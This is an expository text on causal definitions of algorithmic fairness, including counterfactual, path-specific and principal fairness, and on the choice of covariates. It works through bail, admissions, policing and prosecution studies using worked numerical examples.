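Suppose Dana belongs to group B. Her opportunities are 4 on some scale, and would have been 6 in group A. Her preparation is 10 times her opportunities, plus 10. Her score is her preparation plus 5 times her opportunities, minus 5. The +10 and −5 stand for personal factors that do not depend on race. The college requires a score of 85 from group A and 80 from group B.

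| | Actual | Race changed along the chosen path | Race changed along every path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunities | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Preparation | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| Test score | 50 + 20 − 5 = 65 | 50 + 30 − 5 = 75 | 70 + 30 − 5 = 95 |
| Required score | 80 | 80 | 85 |
| Decision | Reject | Reject | Admit |

Dana's race changes the decision, but not through the path the committee objects to. If the college required only 70 from group B, that path would also change the decision, because it would raise her score from 65 to 75.

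Path-specific fairness applies this calculation to averages. Among applicants who match on the chosen characteristics, the college must admit the same share as it would if race changed along the chosen paths. This is the same as counterfactual fairness if the chosen paths include every path and applicants are matched on all the recorded characteristics.

No experiment could produce Dana's score of 75, because she would have to grow up with her actual opportunities, which determine her preparation, and then take the test as someone who had grown up with better ones. Researchers could calculate the score from the equations, but they rarely know them, so they often assume cross-world independence instead. In this example, that means assuming that the preparation people would have with poor opportunities is unrelated to how they would do on the test with good opportunities and a given level of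 preparation.

The result can depend entirely on this assumption. Suppose half of all applicants would be well prepared if they had poor opportunities. An experiment assigns both opportunities and preparation. Among applicants given good opportunities, half of those assigned to be well prepared pass the test, and none of the others do. The auditor wants to know how many applicants would pass with good opportunities but the preparation they would have had with poor ones. The answer is 50% if the people who would be well prepared despite poor opportunities are the same people who would pass when given good opportunities and preparation, and zero if they are the other half. Assuming cross-world independence gives 25%. Imai and Jiang point out that even randomising the intermediate variable, here preparation, does not guarantee that the assumption holds.

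In the admissions example, the auditor must also know how the opportunities each applicant would have under one race relate to those the same applicant would have under the other, because opportunities lie on both the chosen path and the path the committee accepts.

### A rule that uses race and a rule that ignores it

Imai and Jiang use an invented population to show that counterfactual fairness and principal fairness can give opposite results. Their covariate X is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a person with X = x belongs to group 1 with probability x and to group 0 otherwise. X affects group membership, not the reverse, so it could be a measure of ancestry. In both groups, and at every value of X, 30% of people are safe, 30% dangerous, 20% preventable and 20% backlash. As in the earlier bail examples, D = 1 means detention and Y = 1 means a new crime.

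The first rule detains people if 2.5X − A is at least 1, so the cut-off for X is 0.4 in group 0 and 0.8 in group 1. The second rule detains everyone whose X is at least 0.4, regardless of group.

| Share detained | If everyone were in group 0 | If everyone were in group 1 | Actual group 0 | Actual group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that uses the group | 60% | 20% | 36% | 36% |
| Rule that ignores the group | 60% | 60% | 36% | 84% |

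The first two columns test counterfactual fairness, which the first rule violates and the second satisfies. The last two test principal fairness, which only the first rule satisfies. The rates in those columns apply within every stratum, because the strata are equally common at every value of X.

The 36% figures match despite the different cut-offs because people in group 1 tend to have higher values of X. The share of people above a cut-off c is 1 − c² in group 1 and (1 − c)² in group 0. Both shares are 36% when the cut-off is 0.8 for group 1 and 0.4 for group 0. With a cut-off of 0.4 for everyone, the share of group 1 rises to 84%.

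In this population, X carries no information about how detention would affect anyone. The second rule therefore detains group 1 more than twice as often as group 0 for no reason connected with crime, yet it is counterfactually fair. Kusner and colleagues address cases like this by arguing that if a mother's race affects her child's race, both should normally count as protected attributes. If X counts as protected for the same reason, both rules violate counterfactual fairness.

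Imai and Jiang compare detention rates for the whole population, which is a weaker test than comparing decisions for each person. If changing people's race would cause some to be detained and an equal number of others to be released, the rates would match even though race affected many decisions.

### Whether a person's race can change

*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) explains that, on the counterfactual view, race caused worse treatment if a person would have been treated better "had their race and only their race been different". Critics doubt that this is a real possibility. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) quotes the statistician Paul Holland, who wrote in 1986 that for an attribute to change, the unit must change and "no longer be the same unit". Holland's slogan was "no causation without manipulation".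 In *Causation and Race*, Holland (2003) still gave race a role in causal studies, because it can help show how the effects of things researchers can change, such as a training course, differ between groups.

Another problem is deciding when in a person's life to imagine their race changing. In a 1984 television sketch, the comedian Eddie Murphy put on white make-up to see how New Yorkers would treat him as a white man. But Murphy's race had already influenced his education, speech and career. An analyst who holds these fixed leaves out part of the effect of race, and one who lets them change has to make up a different life history for him.

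Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal diagrams, and others reply that an effect can exist even if nobody can make the change. Kohler-Hausmann agrees that the practical obstacle is not the main problem, but objects that switching race while leaving everything else alone treats race as nothing more than its outward signs, such as skin colour. If race is a social category, those signs matter because of slavery, segregation and other institutions, and these institutions also affect how people interpret someone's clothes, neighbourhood or criminal record.

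*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) extends the objection to causal diagrams. One example it discusses is a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants got in. The overall gap arose because women more often applied to competitive departments, and it vanished within departments. Pearl's diagram has one arrow from sex to admission and another from sex to choice of department. Separating the two effects requires modularity, the assumption that the mechanism behind one arrow can be changed without altering the others.

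Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that modularity fails because the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in our society, not a separate effect of it. They compare this to a diagram with separate arrows from "Catholic" to attending Sunday Mass and to believing in the resurrection. If modularity held, all Catholics could attend synagogue on Saturdays instead without changing the other effects of being Catholic.

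They accept that an individual Catholic can skip Mass, so the objection has less force against a claim about a single decision. Finding out whether a college would have admitted an applicant with a different name on the form does not require changing what anyone thinks of mathematics. The objection has more force against counterfactual fairness, which depends on what the applicant's schooling would have been. Path-specific fairness does not avoid the problem either, because it still begins by switching race at the top of a diagram (essay in Phenomenal World, 2019).

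### Changing perceived race

In *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, Greiner and Rubin (2011) respond by studying perceived race instead of actual race. The subject of the experiment is the decision-maker, and the treatment is the perception that an applicant is, say, black. In *Timing Is Everything*, Greiner dates the treatment from the moment the decision-maker first perceives the trait. The applicant's education and work history came earlier, so the perception cannot have affected them, and a researcher can hold them fixed.

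Kohler-Hausmann notes that this test assumes decision-makers share one clear idea of each racial category, and that it does not matter how they learn an applicant's race. Kohler-Hausmann also quotes Maya Sen and Omar Wasow, who note that an experimenter controls only the signal, such as a name, and rarely observes what the decision-maker perceives.

The test also leaves out any effect race had before the decision-maker learned the person's race. Suppose police arrest black people for minor offences that they overlook in white people. A judge who detains everyone with three previous arrests passes the test, even if some of the black defendants would have been arrested only once if they had been white. Greiner accepted in a 2007 talk, *Potential Outcomes And Causal Effects of Immutable Characteristics*, that the approach fits only some civil rights concerns.

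An auditor can test software by changing the recorded race and running the program again. If race is not an input, the measured effect is always zero, so the car insurer that used only the score would pass. Changing a name or a photograph would reveal more if the program uses them.

Even when the decision-maker is a person, it may be unclear what the experiment has changed. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) cites studies in which names common among black Americans led people to form beliefs about class and criminal records. In other research, people were more likely to describe a push as violent if they thought a black person had done it, and more likely to classify someone in high-status clothing as white.

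Suppose an employer sees a name that suggests the applicant's race, assumes that the applicant is poor and rejects the application. A researcher could treat the assumption about poverty as part of perceiving race, or could remove it by stating every applicant's family income. The two designs may give different results, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that choosing between them requires a view about which similarities entitle people to equal treatment.

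### Bounds on counterfactual fairness

Even with an accurate causal diagram, the data often do not identify counterfactual fairness measures. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, developed a method for estimating a range. An analyst supplies a dataset in which every variable has a limited number of values, a fairness measure, background knowledge and an acceptable error rate. The method then works as follows:

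1. A program finds the causal diagrams that fit the statistical relationships in the data.
2. The analyst discards diagrams that conflict with background knowledge, such as any in which a criminal record affects age.
3. For each remaining diagram, a second program repeatedly draws complete causal models that fit the data, including unobserved factors, and calculates the fairness measure in each.
4. The program sorts the results and reports the middle 95%.

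Unobserved factors could take any form, but Rho and colleagues prove that a limited number of values for each factor is enough to reproduce both the data and the fairness measure, which makes the third step possible. With four yes-or-no variables, 17 values are enough. The resulting interval is not a strict bound, because some models outside the middle 95% also fit the data. Where the data cannot distinguish between models, the interval also depends on how likely the analyst initially assumed each one to be.

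The method estimates three effects. The direct effect goes straight from the attribute to the decision, and the indirect effect passes through intermediate variables such as previous offences. The spurious effect is an association between the attribute and the decision because something else influences both. In a simulation with 50,000 records and four yes-or-no variables, the intervals contained the true values of all three effects.

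Rho and colleagues then applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts reoffending, using data that the news organisation ProPublica published in 2016. The outcome was a score above 5 out of 10, which is bad for the defendant. Their main results had intervals of these widths, in percentage points:

| Attribute | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect |
|---|---|---|---|
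| Race (African-American or other) | Zero by assumption | Zero by assumption | 4 |
| Age (over 30 or under) | 42 | 8 | 58 |
| Sex | Zero by assumption | 19 | 28 |

Rho and colleagues also give an interval width of 42 points for the spurious effect of age, but both intervals are too wide to show whether the effect is positive or negative. They conclude that being older directly lowers the chance of a high score, although the interval for one version of this effect just includes zero.

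The intervals for the counterfactual fairness measure were also wide. For women with a misdemeanour charge and at most two previous offences, being male would have raised the chance of a high score by 8 to 47 percentage points. For women with a felony charge and more than two previous offences, it would have lowered the chance by 2 to 41 percentage points.

The result for race is less informative than its narrow interval suggests. Rho and colleagues report that COMPAS satisfies counterfactual fairness with respect to race, but this follows from their diagram, which has no arrow from race to the charge, previous offences or the score. Their introductory example, however, includes an arrow from race to criminal record, because judges may punish the same act more strictly for defendants of a particular race.

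If race has no effect on the score, the spurious effect is the difference between the groups' rates of high scores. That difference was 25 percentage points, with an interval of 23 to 28. An auditor checking statistical parity would have found the same gap by counting the high scores in each group. Rho and colleagues argue that the gap should still count as unfair, since an algorithm could use or infer something related to race, such as a postcode.

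### Effects of race and harm from decisions

The earlier bail examples showed that race can affect a decision without making the outcome worse for anyone, and that a decision can harm people even when race played no part in it. Race makes someone worse off through a decision only if it changes the decision about that person and the change leads to a worse outcome. In symbols, D(a) differs from D(a′), and Y(D(a)) is worse than Y(D(a′)).

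In Imai and Jiang's population, a decision can depend on group membership without affecting whether the arrestee commits a new crime, and the reverse also occurs. Under the rule that uses the group, the decision depends on group membership for the 40% of arrestees whose X lies between 0.4 and 0.8. Of these, 60% are safe or dangerous, so for 24% of all arrestees a change of group would change the decision but not whether they commit a new crime. Under the rule that ignores the group, no decision depends on group membership, but the court detains 60% of arrestees. A fifth of those detained are backlash arrestees, who commit a new crime only if detained, so with release as the default action, detention causes 12% of all arrestees to commit a new crime.

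The first rule looks worse if the outcome is loss of freedom. It detains people in group 0 whose X is between 0.4 and 0.8 but would release them if they were in group 1, so 16% of all arrestees are in jail only because of their group.

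## Choosing which covariates to hold fixed

Suppose a court detains 60% of arrestees with a previous arrest on record and 20% of those without one, in both group A and group B. Each group has 1,000 arrestees, but 700 in group A have a previous arrest on record, compared with 300 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Detained, with a record | 420 of 700 | 180 of 300 |
| Detained, without a record | 60 of 300 | 140 of 700 |
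| Detained, everyone | 480 (48%) | 320 (32%) |

An auditor who compares people with the same record finds no disparity, while one who compares whole groups finds a gap of 16 percentage points. Both have counted correctly, but they disagree about whether the record should be a conditioning covariate, meaning a characteristic that the auditor holds fixed when comparing groups.

A criminal record looks like a legitimate ground for detention if people in group A really have offended more often and past offending predicts new crime. But suppose that 700 people in each group have committed an earlier offence, and that the police patrol group A's neighbourhoods more heavily. As a result, they arrested all 700 past offenders in group A but only 300 in group B. The court then detains 420 of the 700 past offenders in group A (60%) and 260 of the 700 in group B (37%). Holding the record fixed hides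 this gap in detention rates because unequal policing produced the difference in records.

### Three reasons to use a covariate

Auditors use covariates for three purposes, which are easy to confuse:

- **Removing confounding:** adjusting for more of what the judge knew makes unconfoundedness more plausible.
- **Tightening bounds:** dividing people by covariates can narrow the range of possible values for a quantity such as the harmed share.
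- **Defining who is similarly placed:** an auditor who holds a covariate fixed for this purpose accepts it as a reason to treat people differently.

Covariates can be held fixed to remove confounding or to define who is similarly placed, and only the second use involves a moral choice about fairness. The two purposes need separate lists of covariates. For example, Imai and Jiang suggest including a protected attribute, such as race, among the covariates that remove confounding if it is unclear whether the judge used it, but an auditor cannot compare racial groups while holding race fixed.

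An auditor can also use a covariate to estimate outcomes without holding it fixed when comparing groups. Suppose that, in both groups, half of the arrestees with a record would commit a new crime if released, compared with a fifth of those without one. The auditor estimates these rates separately, because the court releases the two kinds of arrestee at different rates, and then averages them within each group. This gives an overall rate of 41% for group A and 29% for group B. The auditor can use the record in this calculation without treating it as a fair reason for detention.

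### Fairness at each value of a covariate

Conditional principal fairness requires the decision to be independent of the protected attribute among people who share both a principal stratum and the chosen covariates, W:

Pr(D | R, W, A) = Pr(D | R, W).

Suppose detention prevents all new crime, so every arrestee is either preventable or safe. Among people with a record, the court detains 90% of preventable arrestees and 30% of safe ones. Among people without a record, it detains 60% and 10%. These rates are the same in both groups and produce the totals in the first table.

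| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Preventable, with a record | 315 of 350 | 135 of 150 |
| Preventable, without a record | 36 of 60 | 84 of 140 |
| All preventable arrestees | 351 of 410 (86%) | 219 of 290 (76%) |
| Safe, with a record | 105 of 350 | 45 of 150 |
| Safe, without a record | 24 of 240 | 56 of 560 |
| All safe arrestees | 129 of 590 (22%) | 101 of 710 (14%) |

Principal fairness holds among people with the same record but fails overall. Imai and Jiang call this general problem infra-marginality. It occurs when a criterion holds at every value of a covariate but fails in the whole population because some values of the covariate are more common in one group.

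Under their Theorem 4, if the strata are independent of the protected attribute given W, conditional principal fairness implies counterfactual equalized odds, statistical parity, calibration and accuracy, all conditional on W. The court meets this condition when W is the record, because in both groups half of the people with a record and a fifth of those without one are preventable. If monotonicity also holds, conditional principal fairness is equivalent to conditional statistical parity, calibration and accuracy together. The proof applies the earlier argument for equal strata separately at each value of W.

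A causal graph shows where a suitable W might come from. In Imai and Jiang's graph, the arrows run as follows:

| Cause | What it affects |
|---|---|
| Historical processes, such as slavery and segregation laws | Parents' characteristics, the arrestee's experiences, the stratum and the judge's decision |
| Parents' characteristics, including their race and income | The arrestee's race, experiences and stratum |
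| The arrestee's race | The arrestee's experiences and the judge's decision |
| The arrestee's experiences | The stratum and the judge's decision |

Race has no direct effect on the stratum in this model, so the two are related only through history, parents and experiences. Holding all three fixed makes race and the stratum independent. An auditor can partly check whether holding a recorded set of covariates W fixed does the same. Under unconfoundedness and monotonicity, the auditor can identify from the data what share of each racial group belongs to each stratum at every value of W. At each value, these shares should be the same across groups if W makes race and the stratum independent.

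Imai and Jiang warn that the theorem does not justify holding W fixed. Suppose a court detains everyone whose parents were poor and releases everyone else. If W includes parents' income, the decision depends only on W, so the court satisfies every conditional criterion. Yet if most parents in group A were poor and most in group B were not, parents' income is a proxy for group membership, and the court detains most of group A and few people in group B.

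If a definition is based on the effect of race, holding experiences fixed removes part of that effect, so some researchers use path-specific fairness instead. In this graph, race would still affect the decision directly, but conditional principal fairness could hold if that direct effect happened to cancel the association that history creates between race and the decision.

### Adjusting for too little or too much

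Many auditors use a regression to compare decisions about people with similar characteristics. Leaving out a relevant factor causes omitted-variable bias. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) describes the opposite mistake, included-variable bias, which comes from adjusting for factors that do not justify the decision.

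*Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) was a US Supreme Court case about an employer that required a high-school diploma for jobs without having shown that a diploma mattered for them. Black applicants were less likely to have one. A regression that held diplomas fixed could show equal treatment, even though the diploma requirement was the problem.

Their alternative, risk-adjusted regression, has three steps:

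1. Use all the recorded covariates to estimate the risk that the decision is meant to address.
2. Compare decisions across groups among people with the same estimated risk.
3. Calculate how much the result could change if the decision-maker saw something that the data do not contain.

The 2019 version of the paper applied this method to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011. The decision was whether to frisk, and the risk was the chance that a frisk would find a weapon. Officers learned whether someone had a weapon mainly by frisking them, so the researchers estimated the risk for people who were not frisked from people with similar records. They fitted the risk model to stops from 2008 and 2009, then compared frisk rates for stops from 2010 and 2011.

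Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. The table compares the odds of a frisk, meaning the number of people frisked divided by the number not frisked, with the odds for white people:

| What the comparison holds fixed | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Almost everything recorded before the frisk | 1.2 | 1.2 |
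| Estimated risk | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Adjusting for almost everything made the disparity look small, partly because the covariates included reasons such as "furtive movements", which were related to race but predicted weapons poorly. Adjusting for risk made the disparity larger than in the raw figures because, among the people officers stopped, white people were more likely to have a weapon (2.7%, against 1.5% for black people and 1.7% for Hispanic people).

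Jung and colleagues also created artificial data in which race played no direct part in the decision to frisk. A regression with all the covariates correctly found almost no direct effect of race. Yet among people with the same risk, the odds of being frisked were 1.6 times as high for black people as for white people, and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic people. The regression tests whether officers respond to race itself, while the comparison at equal risk tests whether risk justifies the different burdens that their decisions place on each group.

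The weapon rates also do not prove that officers stopped black and Hispanic people on weaker evidence, because comparing average rates creates an infra-marginality problem in a narrower sense of the term. Suppose officers stop everyone with at least a 2% chance of having a weapon. In one group, half of the people stopped have a 2% chance and half have a 4% chance. In the other, half have a 2% chance and half have a 10% chance. The average rates are 3% and 6%, although officers applied the same threshold. The averages differ because they include people well above the threshold, whose chances of having a weapon do not show where the threshold lies.

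Comparing people at the same risk avoids this problem. This comparison closely resembles Plecko and Bareinboim's benefit fairness, with finding a weapon as the benefit. It still requires a moral judgement that risk is the only legitimate reason for a frisk. Jung and colleagues added location because police might argue that frisks deter more crime in some neighbourhoods.

The conclusion can also depend on how the auditor averages over levels of risk. Officers frisked low-risk Hispanic people more often than equally low-risk black people, but the order reversed at high risk. By contrast, they frisked both groups more often than white people at every level of risk. That disparity remained when the researchers allowed for an unrecorded factor that tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon.

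### Records that exist only for people who were stopped

Auditors can also hold a variable fixed without meaning to. Police databases usually contain only people officers have stopped, so a study that uses them to measure racial bias in the use of force holds the stop fixed. If race affects whom officers stop, the black and white people in the database are not comparable.

In *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) analyse this problem by imagining a person of another race in the same encounter, with the place, time and behaviour unchanged. Suppose officers see 1,000 black people and 1,000 white people in similar circumstances, and in each group 100 are fighting and 200 are loitering. Officers stop everyone who is fighting, but stop loiterers only if they are black.

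| | Stops | Uses of force | Force per stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, fighting | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Black, loitering | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Black, total | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| White, fighting | 100 | 30 | 30% |

The database seems to show that officers treat white people more harshly. But if the 300 black people had been white, officers would have stopped only 100 of them and used force on 30, so half of the 60 uses of force happened because of race. In general, under Knox and colleagues' assumptions, the effect of race on the use of force against stopped black people is

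(force rate for stopped black people − force rate for stopped white people) + ρ × (force rate for stopped white people),

where ρ is the share of stopped black people whom officers would not have stopped if they had been white. In the example, this is −10 points + ⅔ × 30 points = +10 points, or 30 of the 300 people.

Adding more covariates would not remove the problem. If the database recorded behaviour, an auditor could compare the force rates for black and white people who were fighting, but the database would contain no white loiterers to compare with the black loiterers.

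Knox and colleagues assume that officers report every use of force, never stop a white person they would have ignored if that person were black, and are at least as likely to use force in stops they would have made regardless of race as in other stops. They also assume that encounters with each group are comparable once the auditor adjusts for recorded circumstances. They accept that this last assumption is strong, but point out that earlier studies relied on it too.

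They applied the method to about 5 million stops in New York between 2003 and 2013, reanalysing work by the economist Roland Fryer. They could learn almost nothing about ρ from the records alone, so they took a value of 0.32 for black people from an earlier study of the same police force. Another study implied a value of at least 0.34. Officers had used force against black and Hispanic people 779,894 times. The usual method attributed 10% of these cases to race, while the corrected method attributed 39%.

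The usual method found that race accounted for 2.4 extra cases per 1,000 stops of officers pushing Hispanic people against a wall. The *Erratum* (2020) lowers the corrected minimum from 26 to 22. The *Corrigendum* (2026) corrects a table that had used 0.35 instead of 0.32 for black people, which changed the estimates only slightly.

An auditor who had a count of everyone officers saw would not need to borrow a value of ρ. In the example, officers used force on 6% of the black people they saw and 3% of the white people, so race added 3 percentage points. Knox and colleagues suggest getting such a count from highway cameras, which photograph passing cars whether or not the police stop them.

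### Measuring discrimination at a later stage

Selection into the records does not rule out every study of discrimination. Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, consider prosecutors who read police reports and decide whom to charge. As in Greiner's approach, the effect of race begins when the prosecutor perceives it, so an auditor can hold the earlier arrest fixed, even if it depended on race, and estimate

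E[D(black) − D(white) | M = 1],

where D = 1 means that the prosecutor brings charges, which is bad for the arrestee, and M = 1 means that the police made an arrest. D(black) is the decision the prosecutor would make if the file described the arrestee as black.

The auditor can identify this effect from the data if two conditions hold, subset ignorability and overlap. Subset ignorability means that, among arrested people with the same recorded covariates, the race the prosecutor perceives is independent of the decisions the prosecutor would make for each perceived race. Overlap means that each combination of covariates has some chance of occurring with each race. The auditor can then compare charging rates within each combination and average the differences, weighting each by the number of arrested people with that combination.

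A biased police report need not bias this estimate, because the estimate measures whether the prosecutor would treat the same report differently if it described someone of another race. In simulations with discriminatory arrests and reports, the method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 94% to 96% of the time when the auditor had everything the prosecutor had seen, but at most 30% of the time when the police report was missing.

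Gaebler and colleagues then studied felony arrests in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. After adjustment, prosecutors charged men 2.5 percentage points more often than women (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 3.7). They charged black people 0.8 points less often than white people (interval 1.8 points less to 0.2 points more). An unrecorded factor as informative as criminal history could not have reversed the direction of either estimate, but one as informative as the alleged offence could have reversed the estimate for race.

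These results concern only the prosecutors. In 1,637 drug possession cases, prosecutors charged black and white people at nearly the same rate, yet black people made up 62% of those charged, far more than their share of the county's population.

Knox and colleagues argue that measuring a later effect from records of stops requires assuming that officers are equally likely to use force in racially motivated stops and in other comparable stops. Gaebler and colleagues reply that this assumption is sufficient but not necessary. They agree, however, that force by the officer who made the stop is hard to study. The officer's perception of race is hard to imagine changing between the stop and the use of force, and the officer's sense of threat can influence both decisions without appearing in the records.

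An earlier starting point does not capture all discrimination either. A study that counts everyone officers see still leaves out the decision about where to patrol, which may have depended on race.

### Justifying and testing the choice

Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, propose that auditors complete a Causal Card, which records the assumptions behind a fairness claim, what the analysis leaves out and whether other reasonable models give the same result. They separate uncertainty about missing causes, which better data may reduce, from moral disagreement about whether a variable is a legitimate reason for a decision. An auditor could justify and test a set of covariates in a similar way:

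1. **Name the decision and when it begins.** An auditor studying a prosecutor can hold the police report fixed, but one studying the police cannot, because officers' perception of race may have influenced what they wrote.
2. **State what each covariate is for.** It may remove confounding, tighten bounds or define who is similarly placed.
3. **Defend each covariate that defines who is similarly placed.** Explain how it relates to the purpose of the decision and how people came to have it. An arrest record may predict new crime and still reflect heavier policing.
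4. **Report results with and without disputed covariates.** For the court with 1,000 arrestees in each group, the gap is 16 points overall and zero among people with the same record. If heavier policing explains the records, it is 23 points among past offenders.
5. **Look for missing people.** Check that both groups appear at each combination of covariates, and find out which earlier decisions determined who entered the data.
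6. **Test for missing factors.** Calculate how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to reverse the result, and compare it with factors in the data.
7. **Limit the conclusion to what the evidence supports.** If the disparity disappears only when the auditor holds arrest records fixed, the auditor can conclude that the court treats people with the same record alike, but not that the record is a fair basis for detention.

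## What happens when fairness definitions are imposed as design rules

An auditor can use a fairness definition to examine past decisions. If a gap appears, the auditor looks for its cause, which may be acceptable. A designer can instead require any new decision rule to satisfy the definition. A definition can suit one use and not the other. In the earlier surgery example, a violation of principal fairness gave the hospital a reason to look for a better test, but requiring the rule to satisfy principal fairness would have sent some operations to patients who were less likely to benefit.

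Researchers often use fairness definitions as design rules. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), for example, describes an institution that picks the most useful rule among those that satisfy statistical parity or a similar constraint. Outside research, a 2019 Idaho bill would have required equal error rates across groups in pretrial risk scores, but it did not pass, according to *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023). In an earlier version of that paper, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argued that equal error rates and other non-causal definitions work badly both for detecting discrimination and for designing rules.

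Nilforoshan and colleagues extended the argument about design to causal definitions, which they divide into two families:

- **Limits on how decisions affect disparities.** These include conditional principal fairness, counterfactual equalized odds and counterfactual predictive parity. The last requires that, among rejected applicants, the share who would have graduated if admitted is the same in every group.
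- **Limits on how the protected attribute affects decisions.** These are counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness.

### A committee that wants graduates and diversity

Their main example is the college admissions case described earlier, in which the college has too few places for its applicants. As before, D = 1 means admission, and Y = 1, the good outcome, means a degree from any college. The value of admitting someone with recorded characteristics x is

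u(x) = E[Y(1) | X = x] + λ × 1[x belongs to the target group].

The first term is the applicant's chance of graduating if admitted. The second is a bonus for applicants from a group the college wants to admit more of. Committee members may disagree about the size of λ, but none has a negative λ.

One rule strongly Pareto dominates another if it admits no more applicants than there are places and every member strictly prefers it, whatever their λ. Suppose a rule rejects an applicant with an 80% chance of graduating and admits one from the same group with a 10% chance. Swapping them raises the expected number of graduates and leaves diversity unchanged, so every member prefers the swap. A rule that no other rule dominates must therefore set a cut-off for each group and admit the applicants above it.

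### Two cut-offs and three conditions

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,600 applicants, and the college has 900 places. Chances of graduating are spread evenly from 0 to 100% in group A and from 0 to 50% in group B, the target group. If the college admitted everyone, 800 people from group A and 400 from group B would graduate.

Counterfactual equalized odds, with admission as the baseline, requires equal admission rates across the groups among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and equal rates among those who would not. The college must also fill its places, so it has three conditions to meet and only two cut-offs to adjust. Only cut-offs of 72% for group A and 36% for group B fill the places and equalize admission rates among applicants who would graduate. With these cut-offs, the college admits 8% of the applicants from group A who would not graduate and 21% of those from group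 B, so the rates for those applicants are unequal.

The college can satisfy the definition only by giving up cut-offs in at least one group. It could admit everyone in group B whose chance is above 37.5%. In group A, it could admit everyone above 82% and hold a lottery among the rest for the remaining 209 places. The table compares this rule with two that use cut-offs in both groups:

| | Satisfies the definition | Cut-offs, same numbers from each group | Cut-offs, equal numbers |
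|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted from group A | 500 | 500 | 450 |
| Admitted from group B | 400 | 400 | 450 |
| Expected graduates | 525 | 597 | 580 |
| Admitted among would-be graduates (A, B) | 44%, 44% | 53%, 44% | 48%, 48% |
| Admitted among others (A, B) | 19%, 19% | 10%, 19% | 8%, 21% |

Every committee member prefers either of the other rules to the first. The last rule produces 55 more graduates and admits 50 more people from group B.

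The main theorem of Nilforoshan and colleagues generalises this count of conditions and cut-offs. For almost every population, every rule that satisfies counterfactual equalized odds, conditional principal fairness or path-specific fairness has an alternative that strongly dominates it. Principal fairness sets even more conditions, one for each stratum. Counterfactual predictive parity sets only one besides the number of places, so an efficient rule can sometimes satisfy it. However, no efficient rule can do so in a common case where the target group has a lower average graduation rate and the chances of graduating in each group follow a beta distribution, one of a standard family of bell-like or U-shaped curves.

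### What "almost every" means

In the example, the definition and the cut-offs conflict because the best chance in group B is 50%. They would still conflict if it were 60% or 99%. The same cut-off in both groups could satisfy every condition only if the figure were exactly 100%, when the two groups are identical. A figure picked at random from a continuous range would have zero probability of being exactly 100%.

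When characteristics and outcomes have a finite number of possible combinations, a population can be described by the share of people with each combination. "Almost every" in the theorem then means that the exceptions take up zero volume in the space of all such descriptions. For continuous characteristics, the proof uses prevalence, which extends this idea to spaces with infinitely many dimensions.

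The phrase therefore describes possible populations, not a sample of real colleges, and it doesn't indicate how much a college loses. If the best chance in group B were 99%, cut-offs that equalised the first rate would leave a gap of only 0.4 percentage points in the second.

The theorem also requires the value of applicants to vary smoothly, without large groups tied at the same value. Nilforoshan and colleagues give a counterexample in which half of the applicants tie at the cut-off. Because the college can choose whom to admit from the tied group, an efficient rule can satisfy counterfactual equalized odds, even after small changes to the population. The counterexample works only if the college has information that predicts graduation but does not affect how much it values an applicant.

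### When fairness requires a lottery

A second theorem has a more striking result, that the college must admit everyone with the same probability. It applies when fairness must hold among applicants who match on all recorded characteristics, here race and test score. It also needs two further conditions:

1. Race affects every recorded characteristic other than race itself.
2. An applicant with any given score would have some chance of getting each of the other possible scores if they belonged to the other group.

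Suppose the college gives its highest chance of admission, 80%, to people in group A with a score of 90. Counterfactual fairness requires their average chance to stay at 80% if their race were changed to group B. Their scores would then be spread across all the scores in group B. Nobody has a chance above 80%, so the average can be 80% only if everyone in group B has exactly that chance. Each applicant in group A must also match the average for group B, so they all have an 80% chance too.

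Nilforoshan and colleagues also apply the theorem to path-specific fairness, along the path from race through educational opportunities and test score to the decision. But their equations for this path change only the score and leave the applicant's actual race as an input to the decision. Read literally, the equations require everyone within a group to have the same chance of admission, but allow that chance to differ between the two groups. A college could then hold separate lotteries that admit 60% of one group and 45% of the other. The committee would still reject this rule because it ignores test scores.

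Counterfactual fairness does not always require a lottery. The car insurer in the earlier example could satisfy it without one because belonging to group B added exactly one point to every driver's score, which violates the second condition. If race shifted every test score by the same amount, the college could likewise use cut-offs that differed by that amount. Without that uniform shift, a college that also recorded age, which race does not affect, could admit people by age but still not by score.

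### The simulated college

Nilforoshan and colleagues tested the definitions on 100,000 invented applicants, a third of them in the target group, with places for half. Their equations work as follows:

- **Opportunities** average 0 in the target group and 1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1.
- **Preparation** equals opportunities plus random variation with a standard deviation of 1.
- **The test score** is 50 + 4 × opportunities + 4 × preparation + opportunities × preparation, plus random variation with a standard deviation of 7.
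- **The chance of graduating** rises with preparation and with admission. Someone with a preparation of 0 has a 50% chance if admitted and a 38% chance if rejected.

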